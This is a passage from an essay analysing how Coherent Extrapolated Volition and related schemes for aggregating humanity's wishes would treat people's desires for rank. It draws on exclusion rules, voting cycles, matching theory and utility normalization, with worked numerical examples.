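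### Four rules that designers could write

Designers who expected some rank desires to survive could exclude them. The economist John Harsanyi faced a similar problem in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). Like Yudkowsky, he wanted to serve people's informed wishes, meaning what they would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. But he thought some of these preferences would still be antisocial, so he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation of the social good. He held that morality rests on goodwill toward other people, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anybody to help them hurt another out of spite.

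Harsanyi's rule sorts desires by motive, and he lists envy but not ambition among those to exclude. If Fred wants to outrank Steve because it hurts him to see Steve do well, the rule excludes his desire. If Fred likes Steve and simply wants to be the best player in their chess club, he bears no ill will, so his desire stays. But if Steve also wants to be the best, their desires conflict just as much as they would if Fred were hostile, so the rule can keep desires that cannot both be satisfied.

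In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin calls a preference personal if it concerns what the person who holds it will have, and external if it concerns what other people will have. He objects to counting external preferences because they can make a person's share depend on how much others like or respect that person. In one of his examples, a town chooses between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer's wish then gets extra weight from an admirer, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

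Fred's desire to rank above Steve is both personal and external. Fred ranking above Steve is the same fact as Steve ranking below Fred, so the AI could not keep the part about Fred and discard the part about Steve. A strict reading of the rule would remove the whole desire, while a lenient reading would keep it. Dworkin's worry about double counting favours the lenient reading here, since Fred's wish to come first counts only once. The same worry would exclude his fans' wishes for him to come first, as well as a wish for Fred's race to stand above Steve's because Steve's people deserve less. Prejudice of that kind was Dworkin's main concern.

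Dworkin did not expect governments to filter preferences one by one, because votes don't show whether a voter's preferences are personal or external. He defended individual rights partly as a protection against decisions that external preferences might sway. An AI that could read Fred's mind would be better at telling the two kinds apart, but Fred may have only one desire.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) contains a rule that would exclude far more. Cederborg wants to stop a few fanatics from extracting terrible concessions from everyone else under the parliamentary model. He uses an ordinary person, also called Steve, as his example. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. Everyone else gets the same protection.

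This rule removes "I want to rank above you" in most cases. The desire is about you and is not concern for your welfare, so it counts only with your approval. The exception for approval is useful because chess players who enjoy a serious opponent could let each other's desire to win count. The rule would also exclude many desires that people think of as self-defence. If Steve only wants nobody to be above him, that is still a preference about Fred, and Fred could refuse to let it count.

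The rule is harder to apply to someone who wants to be first in the whole world, because some of the billions of people involved might approve while others refused. The AI could discard the wish or count it only as a wish to outrank those who had agreed. Cederborg describes many possible designs and does not settle such details. He also leaves open what counts as concern for someone's well-being. A lord who sincerely believed that his peasants would be happier beneath him might have his wish counted despite their objections, unless the designers let people judge their own welfare or the AI knew that the lord was wrong.

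Arbital's own exclusion is a fallback, used only if the ordinary procedure fails a check. The AI first works out the CEV of everyone alive. Then it works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, and they can accept or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again and discards the parts of people that, given unchecked power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". The contributors vote again, and if they still reject the result, the AI shuts down.

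Yudkowsky designed this for the case in which 90% of humanity would happily live in a world where they had rights and could keep artificial people as slaves. He saw "poetic justice" in it, because anyone who thinks it acceptable to disregard others has no grounds to complain when others disregard them.

The fallback would exclude a would-be tyrant but might well keep the other people who want rank. It sorts people's decision-making by what they would do with power, and Fred might badly want to be above Steve while still caring how Steve's life went. If he would consult Steve before acting and look after his welfare, he passes. The result also depends on how finely the AI divides people into parts. Taken by itself, Fred's desire for first place includes no concern for anyone's welfare, but neither does his hunger. If single drives count as parts, the filter would remove most of a person's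 volition, whereas a considerate person's rank desire survives if only larger patterns of decision count. Arbital does not specify how large a part is. The filter never runs if the contributors are content with the first result.

### Choosing a rule and tampering with the result

Yudkowsky writes that if the designers tamper with CEV just to get the result they think is "right", they "may as well abandon that solution entirely". An exclusion would also add another chance of error, and it might rule out something that made more sense than the designers realised.

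He considers one such adjustment, in which the AI extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. The designers would have to decide that compassion was good and hatred bad. But their ability to make that judgment is part of human psychology, so he would have the AI extrapolate the judgment in everyone, including the designers, and not treat the designers' present verdict as final. Designers who think people should stop caring about rank are likewise making a judgment that others might reach on reflection, and CEV is supposed to determine whether they would.

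To test his own fairness, Yudkowsky imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI and sincerely want to avoid a moral mistake. He would not want them to build in their own list of which desires are wicked, so he thinks he should not build in his. He would let designers stop the project: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would also allow them about three attempts, perhaps including one that extrapolated an idealised human with a push toward altruism. He would call it incompetence if they went through sixteen versions looking for one they liked.

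One could reply that the designers can't avoid making a choice. If they leave rank desires in, they have decided that a wish to stand above others should count, and someone at the bottom of the resulting order could reasonably blame them. Arbital lists this complaint among common first reactions to the subject: whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is really deciding what the AI will do. Yudkowsky accepts that the choice is unavoidable. He writes in the 2004 paper that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones. But he answers that some choices are still fairer than others.

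Yudkowsky even uses an exclusion of his own when he discusses how to choose the procedure. A man called Dennis thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky says he will delete the adviser's name from any advice about what the AI should do, and asks what general policy people would recommend if they could not mention themselves. That leaves Dennis with nothing to recommend. The exclusion keeps Dennis from writing his desire into the rules, but the desire stays in his volition, where it would still count along with everyone else's.

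The objection to tampering is strongest against designers who see an output they dislike and change the rules until they get one they prefer. It is weaker against a rule they adopt beforehand for reasons that people with very different values could accept. Cederborg's rule is arguably of that kind, since it protects everybody equally and doesn't single out any desire as wicked. He did arrive at it by imagining a dreadful outcome, but Yudkowsky has reasoned the same way. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital accepting that the danger Cederborg had found was reason enough to reject one starting point for the bargaining. Cederborg himself says that an AI with his rule would no longer be doing what a group wants, so designers who adopted it would be replacing CEV with something else, perhaps for good reason.

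Yudkowsky prefers starting rules that people can later undo, which gives him a further argument. If designers exclude rank desires at the start, those desires can't influence whether they are readmitted, though people might readmit them for another reason, such as believing that competition improves everyone's work. If designers leave the desires in, extrapolated humanity can vote to exclude them. But everyone who still wanted to be on top would take part in that vote, and enough of them could use it to make their position permanent.

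## Does the requirement of agreement itself exclude rank desires?

If many people still want to outrank others after extrapolation, and the designers have written no rule against such desires, the AI would apply the ordinary rule from 2004. It would act only where there is strong agreement between clear and predictable volitions and no strong disagreement to counter them.

A desire to be first can meet most of these conditions. Plenty of champions enjoy being champions, so the desire need not be muddled, as it would be in someone who longed for a trophy and despised it after winning it. Nor must it have a lot of spread, as it would in a teenager whose ambitions change every month. Someone who has wanted to win for fifty years, and is proud of it, will probably go on wanting to. The distance is also short, since most ambitious people need no long explanation of what they want. The remaining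 condition is that wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and whether Alice's wish to be first meets it depends on what everyone else wants.

### No order wins

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each care only about their own place, and prefer first to second and second to third. ABC stands for the order with Alice first, Bob second and Carol third. The table shows how they would vote between three of the possible orders.

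| Vote | Alice | Bob | Carol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC against CAB | ABC (first, not second) | ABC (second, not third) | CAB (first, not third) | ABC wins 2–1 |
| CAB against BCA | CAB (second, not third) | BCA (first, not third) | CAB (first, not second) | CAB wins 2–1 |
| BCA against ABC | ABC (first, not third) | BCA (first, not second) | BCA (second, not third) | BCA wins 2–1 |

ABC beats CAB, CAB beats BCA, and BCA beats ABC, so majority rule goes in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such circles more than two centuries ago. Schwartz explains in *Cycles and Social Choice* that they make any choice unstable, because whatever the group chooses, some of the voters can replace it with something they like more. The other three orders (ACB, BAC and CBA) form a circle of their own. Any order from one circle ties with any order from the other, because only two people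 swap places and the third does not care.

An AI could still get an answer by holding the votes one after another, but the answer would depend on their order. If it compared ABC with CAB and then the winner with BCA, BCA would win. If it left ABC until last, ABC would win. Yudkowsky jokes that the AI's random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes a program's chance behaviour, might make somebody ruler of Australia. A result that depended on the order of votes or a random seed could hardly be called something that humanity wanted.

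With more people, the majorities get larger. Suppose eight billion people stand in a line, each caring only about their place in it, and the person at the front is moved to the back. Everyone else moves up one place and so favours the change. The same is true each time the move is repeated, and after eight billion moves everyone is back where they started. Each move has about as much support as any proposal could have, so an AI that treated each one as a separate question might repeat the cycle forever. To avoid this, it would have to look for an order that people prefer to all the alternatives, and there isn't one.

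Economists and computer scientists study the same problem as the assignment of houses to people. They call an assignment popular if no other assignment would beat it in a vote. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* (Connor, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that a popular assignment need not exist. In the proof, three people all prefer the same one of two houses. Whatever the assignment, one person has no house, and at least one of the others does not have the better house. If that second person gets the better house and the first gets the worse one, both will vote for the change and outvote the third.

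More houses can sometimes help. Connor and colleagues cite Mahdian's theorem that, when people's tastes are random and independent, there is very probably no popular assignment unless houses considerably outnumber people. But adding places at the bottom of a ranking would not help Alice, Bob and Carol, who all want the top place.

Rank desires are hard to reconcile because they are so alike. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that if everybody's favourite house is different, giving each person their favourite wins a vote against every other assignment. If five or more people all rank the houses in the same order, a chain of votes can lead from any assignment to any other, with at least as many people for each step as against it. The clause about growing up together might therefore make conflicts over rank worse, if it led more people to care about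 the same scale.

Even without votes, an impartial procedure would also have no basis for ranking Alice above Bob, because her wish is exactly like his except that it is hers. If someone swapped their names, the procedure would receive the same information, so it would have to give the same answer. But impartiality would also require it to swap their places in the ranking. It therefore could not put one above the other except by chance. Brandt and colleagues state the general result that no rule for assigning houses to people can treat all people alike and all houses alike and still always choose exactly one assignment. A coin toss would treat Alice and Bob alike, but they would not have agreed in wanting the order it produced.

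The three might try sharing places. If they all tied but liked having people below them, Alice and Bob would each rather share first place with Carol beneath them, and they could outvote her. Carol could then offer Bob first place to himself, with her second and Alice last, and those two would outvote Alice. But that order, BCA, loses to CAB. A ranking with Alice alone at the top and the other two tied below her also loses, because Bob and Carol would vote for a three-way tie.

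Yudkowsky's rule takes account of how strongly people hold a wish, so it is not a simple majority vote. Carol might hate being last more than Alice and Bob enjoy having her there. Her objection would make agreement on a ranking even harder to reach, because objections count for more than support. One person's intense wish can help block what others want, but coherence requires agreement between many people, so Alice could not secure first place by wanting it far more than the others do.

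### Is rank like a pizza topping?

According to Arbital, where extrapolated volitions fail to cohere, such as on pizza toppings, a friendly AI "ought to ignore those places". If the AI treated rank the same way, it would never try to put Alice above Bob or Bob above Alice. It would still serve the wishes they share, such as the wish to be free from pain.

If the AI leaves toppings alone, Alice can have pineapple and Bob can have onions, but they cannot both outrank each other even if it leaves rank alone too. Toppings would be more like rank if the whole group had to share one pizza, though ordering more pizzas would remove that conflict.

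A second ranking would help people who were content to do well in either. Connor and colleagues prove that if each person judges a pair of assignments by the better of their two places, there is always a pair that no single assignment can beat. A second ranking would not help Alice if she wanted to be above Bob on every scale, or on the one scale they both cared about most.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives a reason to expect that most conflicts will be like the one over toppings. The universe is big, and people's non-moral preferences are mostly about how their own lives go, so people can often simply differ. A commenter on Arbital's page accepts that abundance will satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but points out that many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world. A desire for rank is a preference about both one's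 own life and the rest of the world, since Alice can't have the rank she wants unless Bob ranks below her.

Arbital also considers one person whose preferences form a circle: they would choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Few of its suggestions for helping this person would work for Alice, Bob and Carol. A helper could offer the person all the toppings at once and see which one they picked, but if the AI offered Alice, Bob and Carol every possible ranking at once, each would pick one with themselves at the top. A helper could also let the person choose their own topping, but nobody can choose their own rank without affecting someone else's.

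Arbital's most thoughtful suggestion is to explain to the person that their preferences are circular and work out what they would then ask for. The explanation gives that person a reason to change their preferences. But Alice, Bob and Carol each have consistent preferences, so learning that their votes go in a circle gives none of them a reason to want anything different. Arbital's remaining suggestion is to measure how much the person would enjoy each pizza. With three people, the AI would have to compare how much each cared about rank rather than look for agreement.

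According to Arbital, a helper should not refuse to deal with people on the grounds that their preferences do not cohere. If three people each wanted first place, their conflict would not be a reason for the AI to withhold medicine from all of them.

### Agreeing to have a ladder

CEV's requirement of agreement excludes rank desires if agreement means wanting the same outcome. The AI acts only where people agree, and rivals never agree on who should be first, so the AI never acts on anyone's wish to be first. But if people agree whenever they have the same kind of wish, the requirement doesn't exclude rank desires, because "I should be first" could have unanimous support.

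Yudkowsky's wording favours comparing desires by the outcomes they call for. He writes of steering humanity into or away from narrow slices of its possible futures. A future with Alice on top and a future with Bob on top are different slices, even if Alice and Bob use the same words to ask for them. There is also a practical reason to read him this way. The *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* quotes the philosopher Brian Medlin, who argued in 1957 that incompatible desires can never serve as an ultimate principle of conduct, because people whose desires conflict do not know what to do. An AI instructed to put everybody first would have the same problem.

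People who want to be first may also want there to be contests. Rivals who want a chess championship to exist want the same outcome, and one championship could satisfy them all. Rank desires could therefore influence the AI even if it looked only for agreement on outcomes, since they give rivals a shared reason to want contests. The AI might protect the championship and leave the players to decide who wins. People who dislike being ranked would have little reason to object if nobody had to enter.

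Arbital suggests that people who disagree about results might still agree on a procedure. It imagines two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI built with the other's figure or with one in between, but both might accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. Rivals for a title might likewise agree to let a contest decide.

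But the scientists have an advantage over the rivals. Each scientist expects the evidence to prove him right, and the one who is wrong still learns the mass of an electron. A weak chess player does not expect to win, and he learns nothing he is glad to know if he loses.

Arbital admits that it is easier to agree on a method before the AI has produced an answer. But in its version of CEV, the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows. If the AI could predict who would win the championship, the extrapolated players would know too. Voting to hold the championship would then be much the same as voting for the predicted ranking, and the predicted losers might ask for a different game. The players would agree more easily on contests whose results nobody could predict, or that people enjoyed even when they lost.

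### Dennis and everyone else

The most extreme rank desire in Yudkowsky's paper belongs to Dennis, who wants to own the world. Yudkowsky deletes Dennis's name from Dennis's advice, and thinks that even a completely selfish person under the same rule would advise Yudkowsky to ignore people like Dennis. If selfish people cannot put their own name in place of Dennis's, they gain nothing from a policy of giving the world to whoever demands it. Yudkowsky also remarks that his critics always object on Dennis's behalf and never ask for the world themselves.

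Without the names, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are identical, with someone first, someone second and someone third. Alice, Bob and Carol could all accept that, but only because it leaves out everything they disagreed about. Deleting the names therefore allows them to agree that there should be a ranking, but not on who should be at the top.

Dennis might try to describe himself without using his name. If he recommended giving the world to the person with a certain set of fingerprints, Yudkowsky could delete the fingerprints too. The case would be harder if he recommended giving it to the best chess player. Someone could sincerely believe in that general policy, but Dennis might favour it only because he is the best player.

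Dennis's wish still counts once the AI is running, but so do the wishes of everyone who strongly wants him not to own the world. A world permanently under Dennis is a very narrow future, which one person wants and billions oppose, and the 2004 rule requires less agreement to keep humanity out of such a future than to steer humanity into one. The AI would therefore have grounds to stop Dennis from taking over, as well as to refuse to help him. If it treated control of the world as it treats toppings, it would not interfere if Dennis conquered everyone by his own efforts.

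The result is similar even if everyone is like Dennis. Suppose that each person would most like to rule the world forever, but would rather have no permanent ruler than live under somebody else. Everyone except the proposed ruler would then vote against that person's rule, so having no permanent ruler would beat any person's rule by billions of votes to one, without any circle. It would win even though it was nobody's first choice.

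This argument is stronger against a single ruler than against a ruling group. Dennis could look for allies by promising them the places just below his own, and a large group might prefer ruling the rest of humanity to having no rulers. Alice and Bob likewise preferred sharing first place above Carol to a three-way tie. The people at the bottom would object strongly, which would probably be enough to stop the group under the 2004 rule. Yudkowsky's later correction would protect them less, because it would let a large enough majority rewrite the rule.

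Much of the opposition to Dennis would also come from people who do not care about rank but fear what an owner of the world could do to them. Most of them would hardly mind if he wanted only the title of First Person, with no power attached. His rivals for the title would still mind, but there might be few of them. It also matters whether he wants the title permanently, since others could still win it if he had to defend it every year. In a small chess club, Steve may be the only person who minds if Fred is champion for life, and the AI would probably leave the two of them to settle it.

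## Do rank desires cancel out when everyone's wishes are added up?

Votes between Alice, Bob and Carol go in a circle partly because a vote records which ranking each person prefers but not how much they prefer it. An AI could instead give each outcome a utility for each person, which is a number that measures how well the outcome satisfies them. It would then add up each outcome's utilities and choose the outcome with the highest total. Totals cannot go in a circle, because if ABC scores more than CAB, and CAB more than BCA, then ABC also scores more than BCA.

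Adding up wishes can also protect people whom a vote would not. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that won every head-to-head vote would hurt the 49%, but one that added up properly measured utilities would not, because the victims would lose far more than the majority gained.

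In 1955, Harsanyi published a mathematical argument for adding up everyone's wishes. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, applies it to a friendly AI. The argument assumes that the AI and every person choose between gambles consistently by comparing the average utility each would bring. It also assumes that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that there is at least one such pair of options. The AI must then act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Under any other rule, it would sometimes choose an option that everyone liked less than another. The theorem does not set the weights, which help determine whether rank desires cancel.

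### Equal wishes

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each get 2 points of satisfaction from first place, 1 from second and 0 from third. Rank then contributes 3 points to the total, whatever their order.

The same is true of any number of people. Let *h*ᵢ be what person *i* gets from absolute goods, meaning things such as freedom from pain whose value to someone does not depend on how much others have. Let *r*(*k*) be what anybody gets from being in place *k*. The total for a ranking of *n* people is then:

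Total = [*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ] + [*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*n*)]

Reordering the people does not change the second bracket, so the AI's choice depends only on the first. If CBA came with a cure for Bob's headache and ABC did not, the AI would choose CBA, however much Alice minded coming last.

Comparisons with the average cancel too. Suppose each person has an amount *c*ᵢ of something, the average amount is *m*, and each person's satisfaction is *c*ᵢ + *a*(*c*ᵢ − *m*), where *a* is how much they care about the comparison. Adding these up gives:

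Total = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) + *a*(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − *nm*)

Since *nm* equals the sum of everyone's amounts, the second term is zero. For example, if three people have 6, 4 and 2, the average is 4, and their differences from it are 2, 0 and −2, which add up to zero.

Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, show that the result can hold even when people tie. They define a person's status as the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. Whenever one person is above another, this adds 1 to the higher person's status and subtracts 1 from the lower person's, while two people in the same class don't affect each other's status. Total status is therefore zero however an organisation divides up its members, so a bank that appoints several hundred vice-presidents doesn't increase the total status of its staff.

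### Unequal wishes

Rank desires don't cancel out if some people care more about rank than others. Suppose Alice cares five times as much as Carol, and Bob three times as much. The table shows the points for each place multiplied by how much each person cares.

| Ranking | Alice (×5) | Bob (×3) | Carol (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| ACB | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| BAC | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
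| BCA | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| CAB | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| CBA | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Total satisfaction is highest when the people who care most about rank are on top. Xiao (2024), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, finds that this holds for a whole population, where total status stays constant but total satisfaction rises as status goes to the people who value it most. So this AI would not set rank desires aside. It would favor the strongest rank desires over weaker ones, and would move people who had learned to care less about rank down to make room for those who hadn't.

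Comparisons with the average don't cancel, for the same reason. If Alice's *a* is larger than Carol's, moving one unit of wealth from Carol to Alice leaves the average unchanged and raises the total by the difference between their values of *a*. The AI would keep moving wealth to Alice until she had so much that another unit meant less to her than to Carol.

The result also depends on whether people have to compete for their places. Suppose the strength of people's desire for status is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and status runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Xiao's formulas then give an average satisfaction of 1/3 if the AI assigns places in order of desire, and 1/4 if everyone shares one level. If people compete through effort, those who want status most still get the highest places, but the effort uses up half of what people gain and leaves an average of 1/6, which is lower than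 under equality. Xiao shows that the contest can do better than equality if a few people care enormously more than everyone else. An AI that could read the strength of people's desires could assign places without a contest.

### What a tie is worth

In the table's example, a three-way tie would give each person the equivalent of second place, for a total of 9, which is also the average total across the six rankings. But a tie is worth more than second place to someone who wants nobody above them, and less to someone who wants everybody below them.

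Xiao covers both attitudes by varying how much weight people give to others of equal rank. Suppose three people care equally about rank. If each gets a point for each other person who is not above them, a strict ranking yields 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, while a three-way tie yields 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If each gets a point only for those below them, the ranking still yields 3 but the tie yields 0. The ranking and the tie yield the same total only if each person of equal rank counts for half a point.

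Even then, the tie can be better or worse than a ranking, depending on how steeply satisfaction rises from place to place. Suppose that sharing all three places feels like coming second:

| | First | Second | Third | Strict ranking | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly want to win | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Mostly want not to lose | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

If people mainly want to win, an AI that adds up utilities will create a hierarchy, although the total will be the same whoever is at the top. If they mainly want to avoid last place, it will keep everyone level. Everyone cares about rank equally in both cases, so their desires cancel out over who should be first but still determine whether the AI creates a hierarchy.

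These numbers also describe which gambles people would take. Someone in the first row would give up a guaranteed second place for an even chance of coming first or last, but someone in the second row would not. The LessWrong post on Harsanyi's theorem argues that equality matters only because people dislike such risks. If designers gave equality extra weight, the AI might choose an outcome that everyone liked less than an alternative.

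### Envy and pride

In *Cardinal Sins?* (2021), the economist Ed Hopkins studies people who care how far they are above or below others. Each person suffers envy in proportion to the average gap between them and those who have more. They may also feel pride or guilt about their lead over those who have less.

Every gap between two people counts twice in the total, once as a shortfall for the person below and once as a lead for the person above. If Alice has 6, Bob has 4 and Carol has 2, the shortfalls add up to 8 and so do the leads. If a unit of envy lowers the total by as much as a unit of pride raises it, the two cancel, and Hopkins shows that this case is the same as comparison with the average. If each unit of envy takes away ½ a point and each unit of pride adds ¼, the three people lose 2 points overall, and the AI could raise the total by narrowing the gaps. If pride is stronger than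 envy, the AI could raise the total by widening the gaps. Guilt, like envy, lowers the total as gaps widen.

Extrapolation could therefore change whether the sum favors more or less inequality. If people gave up their envy but kept their pride, the AI would have a reason to increase inequality. Harsanyi's proposal to exclude envy would have the same effect if it left people's pride in the sum.

People still compete for rank even when their rank desires cancel out in the total. In a version of the model that Hopkins solves exactly, people divide their income between visible things, such as cars and clothes, and everything else. Suppose everyone has 100 to spend and would spend 50 on visible things if nobody compared themselves with others. With envy and pride both at ½, each person spends 60 on visible things. Nobody ends up ahead, and everyone has 10 less to spend on everything else.

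Hopkins then asks what pattern of spending would give the highest total if nobody's income changed. When people feel both envy and pride, everyone should spend less on visible things, and everyone would be better off. When they feel only envy, the poorest person should spend as much as before and everyone else should spend less, which leaves the richest worse off. He compares the rich to a factory that doesn't suffer from the pollution it sends down a river, so it can only lose by having to stop. If people also feel guilty about being ahead, the loser is usually the richest person but could be the poorest.

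If the AI could redistribute income as well, the highest total would come from complete equality. That result depends on people having the same preferences, and experiments suggest they do not. Hopkins cites Iriberri and Rey-Biel, who found that the largest group of participants showed no concern for how others were doing and the next largest disliked inequality. He also cites Drechsel-Grau and Schmid, who found in a study of spending that people compared themselves only with those above them. If those patterns persisted after extrapolation, the comparisons would not cancel, and the AI would tend to narrow the gaps.

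### Whose scale?

Alice came first in the example because her intensity was 5 and Carol's was 1, but it is unclear how an AI could find such numbers. *comparing utilities*, a collection of extracts from the AI researcher Abram Demski, explains how gambles measure one person's utility. Suppose first place is worth 1 to Alice and third place is worth 0. If she would trade a certain second place for a gamble between first and third only when the chance of first is at least 50%, second place is worth ½. But she would make the same choices if all her numbers were five times as large. The same is true of Carol, so an AI cannot tell from their choices which of them cares more.

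An AI that could read brains might do better. A commenter on the same page thinks that if utility means pleasure and pain, it would be odd to deny that a man under torture and a man enjoying a television series can be compared. The strength of a desire is harder to measure this way. A duke may be calm about his rank because nobody has ever questioned it, and still be willing to give up almost anything to keep it. A nervous clerk may suffer whenever a colleague wins praise but have no wish to outrank anyone.

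Another approach is to put everyone on a common scale by rule. The simplest rule assigns 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to their worst. If Alice, Bob and Carol care only about rank, this removes the differences in intensity, and every order of the three has the same total again.

However, the rule favours people with few interests. Suppose Alice cares only about ranking above Bob, while nine-tenths of what Bob cares about is his health and one-tenth is ranking above Alice. Rank is then worth 1 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob, so the AI ranks Alice above Bob. It would do so even if Bob felt much more strongly about everything than Alice did. Demski adds that the rule rewards people for exaggerating by calling everything they like perfect and everything else dreadful. An AI that could read minds would detect the exaggeration, but people could still gain influence by turning themselves into fanatics.

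*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects the rule for a similar reason. Most of the article is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and it weighs theories much as an AI might weigh people's wishes. In its example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying. The rule treats a lie as being as bad under the second theory as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is under the first, so Sophie must not lie even to a murderer at the door who is looking for her family. Similarly, if someone divided all outcomes into "I am first" and "I am not", the rule would count second place as heavily for them as the worst future imaginable for another person.

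The article tentatively recommends rescaling utilities so that they all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The aim is to give every theory, or every person, an equal say, which is different from measuring how strongly people feel. The article leaves open which of these a common scale should do. If Alice cares five times as much as Carol, a rule that gives them an equal say ignores that difference by design.

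### The voter with one wish

Cederborg argues that scaling everyone's wishes to equal variance would give control of a superintelligence to whoever had the narrowest wishes. A man named Victor, for example, might give the highest utility to one outcome, the immediate creation of one exact AI design with complete control, and the lowest utility to every other outcome. Ordinary people find huge numbers of outcomes nearly ideal and huge numbers nearly terrible, because small changes to a pleasant world leave it pleasant. Victor's utilities vary so little across the possible outcomes that the AI adding up everyone's wishes has to scale his up enormously to match the variance of everyone else's.

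The effect is easy to calculate. If a person considers a share *p* of outcomes good and the rest bad, rescaling to a variance of 1 makes the gap between good and bad equal to:

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

For someone who likes half of all outcomes, the gap is 2. For Victor, who likes one outcome in *N*, it is roughly √*N*. Even if eight billion other people with gaps of 2 all considered Victor's outcome the worst possible, he would get his way once there were more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ equally likely outcomes. A superintelligence would have far more than that to choose from.

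Someone who wants only to be first is less extreme, because he would be content with any world that had him at the top. Suppose he is one of eight billion people and is equally likely to hold any rank. He then likes one in eight billion outcomes, and his gap is about 89,000. He would outweigh about 45,000 opponents with gaps of 2, which is far more influence than he deserves but not enough to overrule humanity.

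He might come first without having to overrule anyone. Suppose each other person's satisfaction rises evenly by about 3.5 from last place to first. Moving him from last to first pushes each of them down one place. Their losses add up to about 3.5, while he gains 89,000, so the AI would put him first. If everyone cared only about coming first, they would all have the same gap in satisfaction between last place and first, and their wishes would cancel.

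Dennis, who wants to own the world, is closer to Victor. He owns it in few possible futures, and the fewer there are, the more his wish counts. He could overrule eight billion opponents, each with a gap of 2, if the share of futures he liked was below about 4 in 10²¹. That share depends on which futures the AI includes and the probability it assigns to each. The article on rescaling acknowledges that its method needs such probabilities, and proposes fixed ones that do not change as the decision-maker learns more. Billions of people could share a scale only if they all used the same probabilities.

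The other rules have problems too. Cederborg points out that Victor also wins under two alternatives that the article considers. One equalises the average difference between two outcomes, which would give the man who wants only to be first a gap of about four billion. The simple scale from 0 to 1 stops Victor, since his gap is no larger than anyone else's, but it brings back the problem with Sophie's lie. Demski reports that Jameson Quinn, a voting expert, warned him strongly against equal variance, and that he came away thinking the simple scale was probably better in practice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a researcher who worked on these methods with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

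### An even balance

The 2004 rules for CEV also take account of how strongly people feel, so they too require comparing one person with another, but only roughly. A sum would put Alice above Bob if her intensity were 5 and his were 4.99, and a tiny mistake by the AI would be enough to reverse the order. Under Yudkowsky's rules, two nearly equal and opposite wishes do not cohere, whichever is slightly stronger. His rules also give more weight to objections, whereas a sum counts a point lost the same as a point gained.

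CEV can depart from the sum of everyone's wishes without contradicting Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem assumes that, for any two outcomes, the AI judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. An AI following the coherence rules may make no such judgment about which of two people should be first, and a small advantage to one outcome in some other respect need not lead the AI to prefer it.

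Suppose the AI is going to build a clinic, and Alice and Bob each want it named after them. Their desires are equally strong, and nobody else cares which name it has. If the AI adds up utilities, the two desires cancel, and any other difference between the names decides the choice. Bob's name is shorter, so the sign would cost slightly less, and the AI names the clinic after him. Under the coherence rules, the AI builds the clinic, because everyone wants one, but leaves the sign blank.

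## Could rank desires stop the AI from acting at all?

The AI can leave the clinic's sign blank, but it cannot treat the patients without changing some people's rank. Suppose Alice is the fastest runner in town, but Bob would be faster if he did not have asthma. Alice then has a reason to object to the AI curing him. Whatever a superintelligence tried to do, somebody might have a similar reason to object.

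The case for deadlock is simplest if people care only about rank. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off by their own standards and nobody worse off. When Alice, Bob and Carol each hold one place in a ranking, nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down, so no change of order is a Pareto improvement. A majority would always prefer some other order, but anyone who moved down would not consent to it. An AI that made only Pareto improvements would therefore leave the three in whatever order it found them.

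The AI could still move all three people to a tie if each wanted only to have nobody above them. Alice would lose nothing by the tie, and the other two would gain. But if Alice enjoys having people below her, she will object to the tie as well.

### When the lost rank outweighs the gain

Most people want other things besides rank. If *h* is what someone gets from absolute goods, such as health, and *r* is what they get from their place, they object to a change when the value of the lost rank exceeds the absolute gain:

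*r*(old place) − *r*(new place) > *h*(after) − *h*(before)

Suppose first place is worth 5 points more to Alice than second place. The AI cures everyone in town of asthma, including Alice, who has a mild case. The cure is worth 2 points to her, but she drops to second place and ends up 3 points worse off, so she objects. If asthma had kept her awake every night and the cure were worth 8 points, she would accept second place because she would still be 3 points better off.

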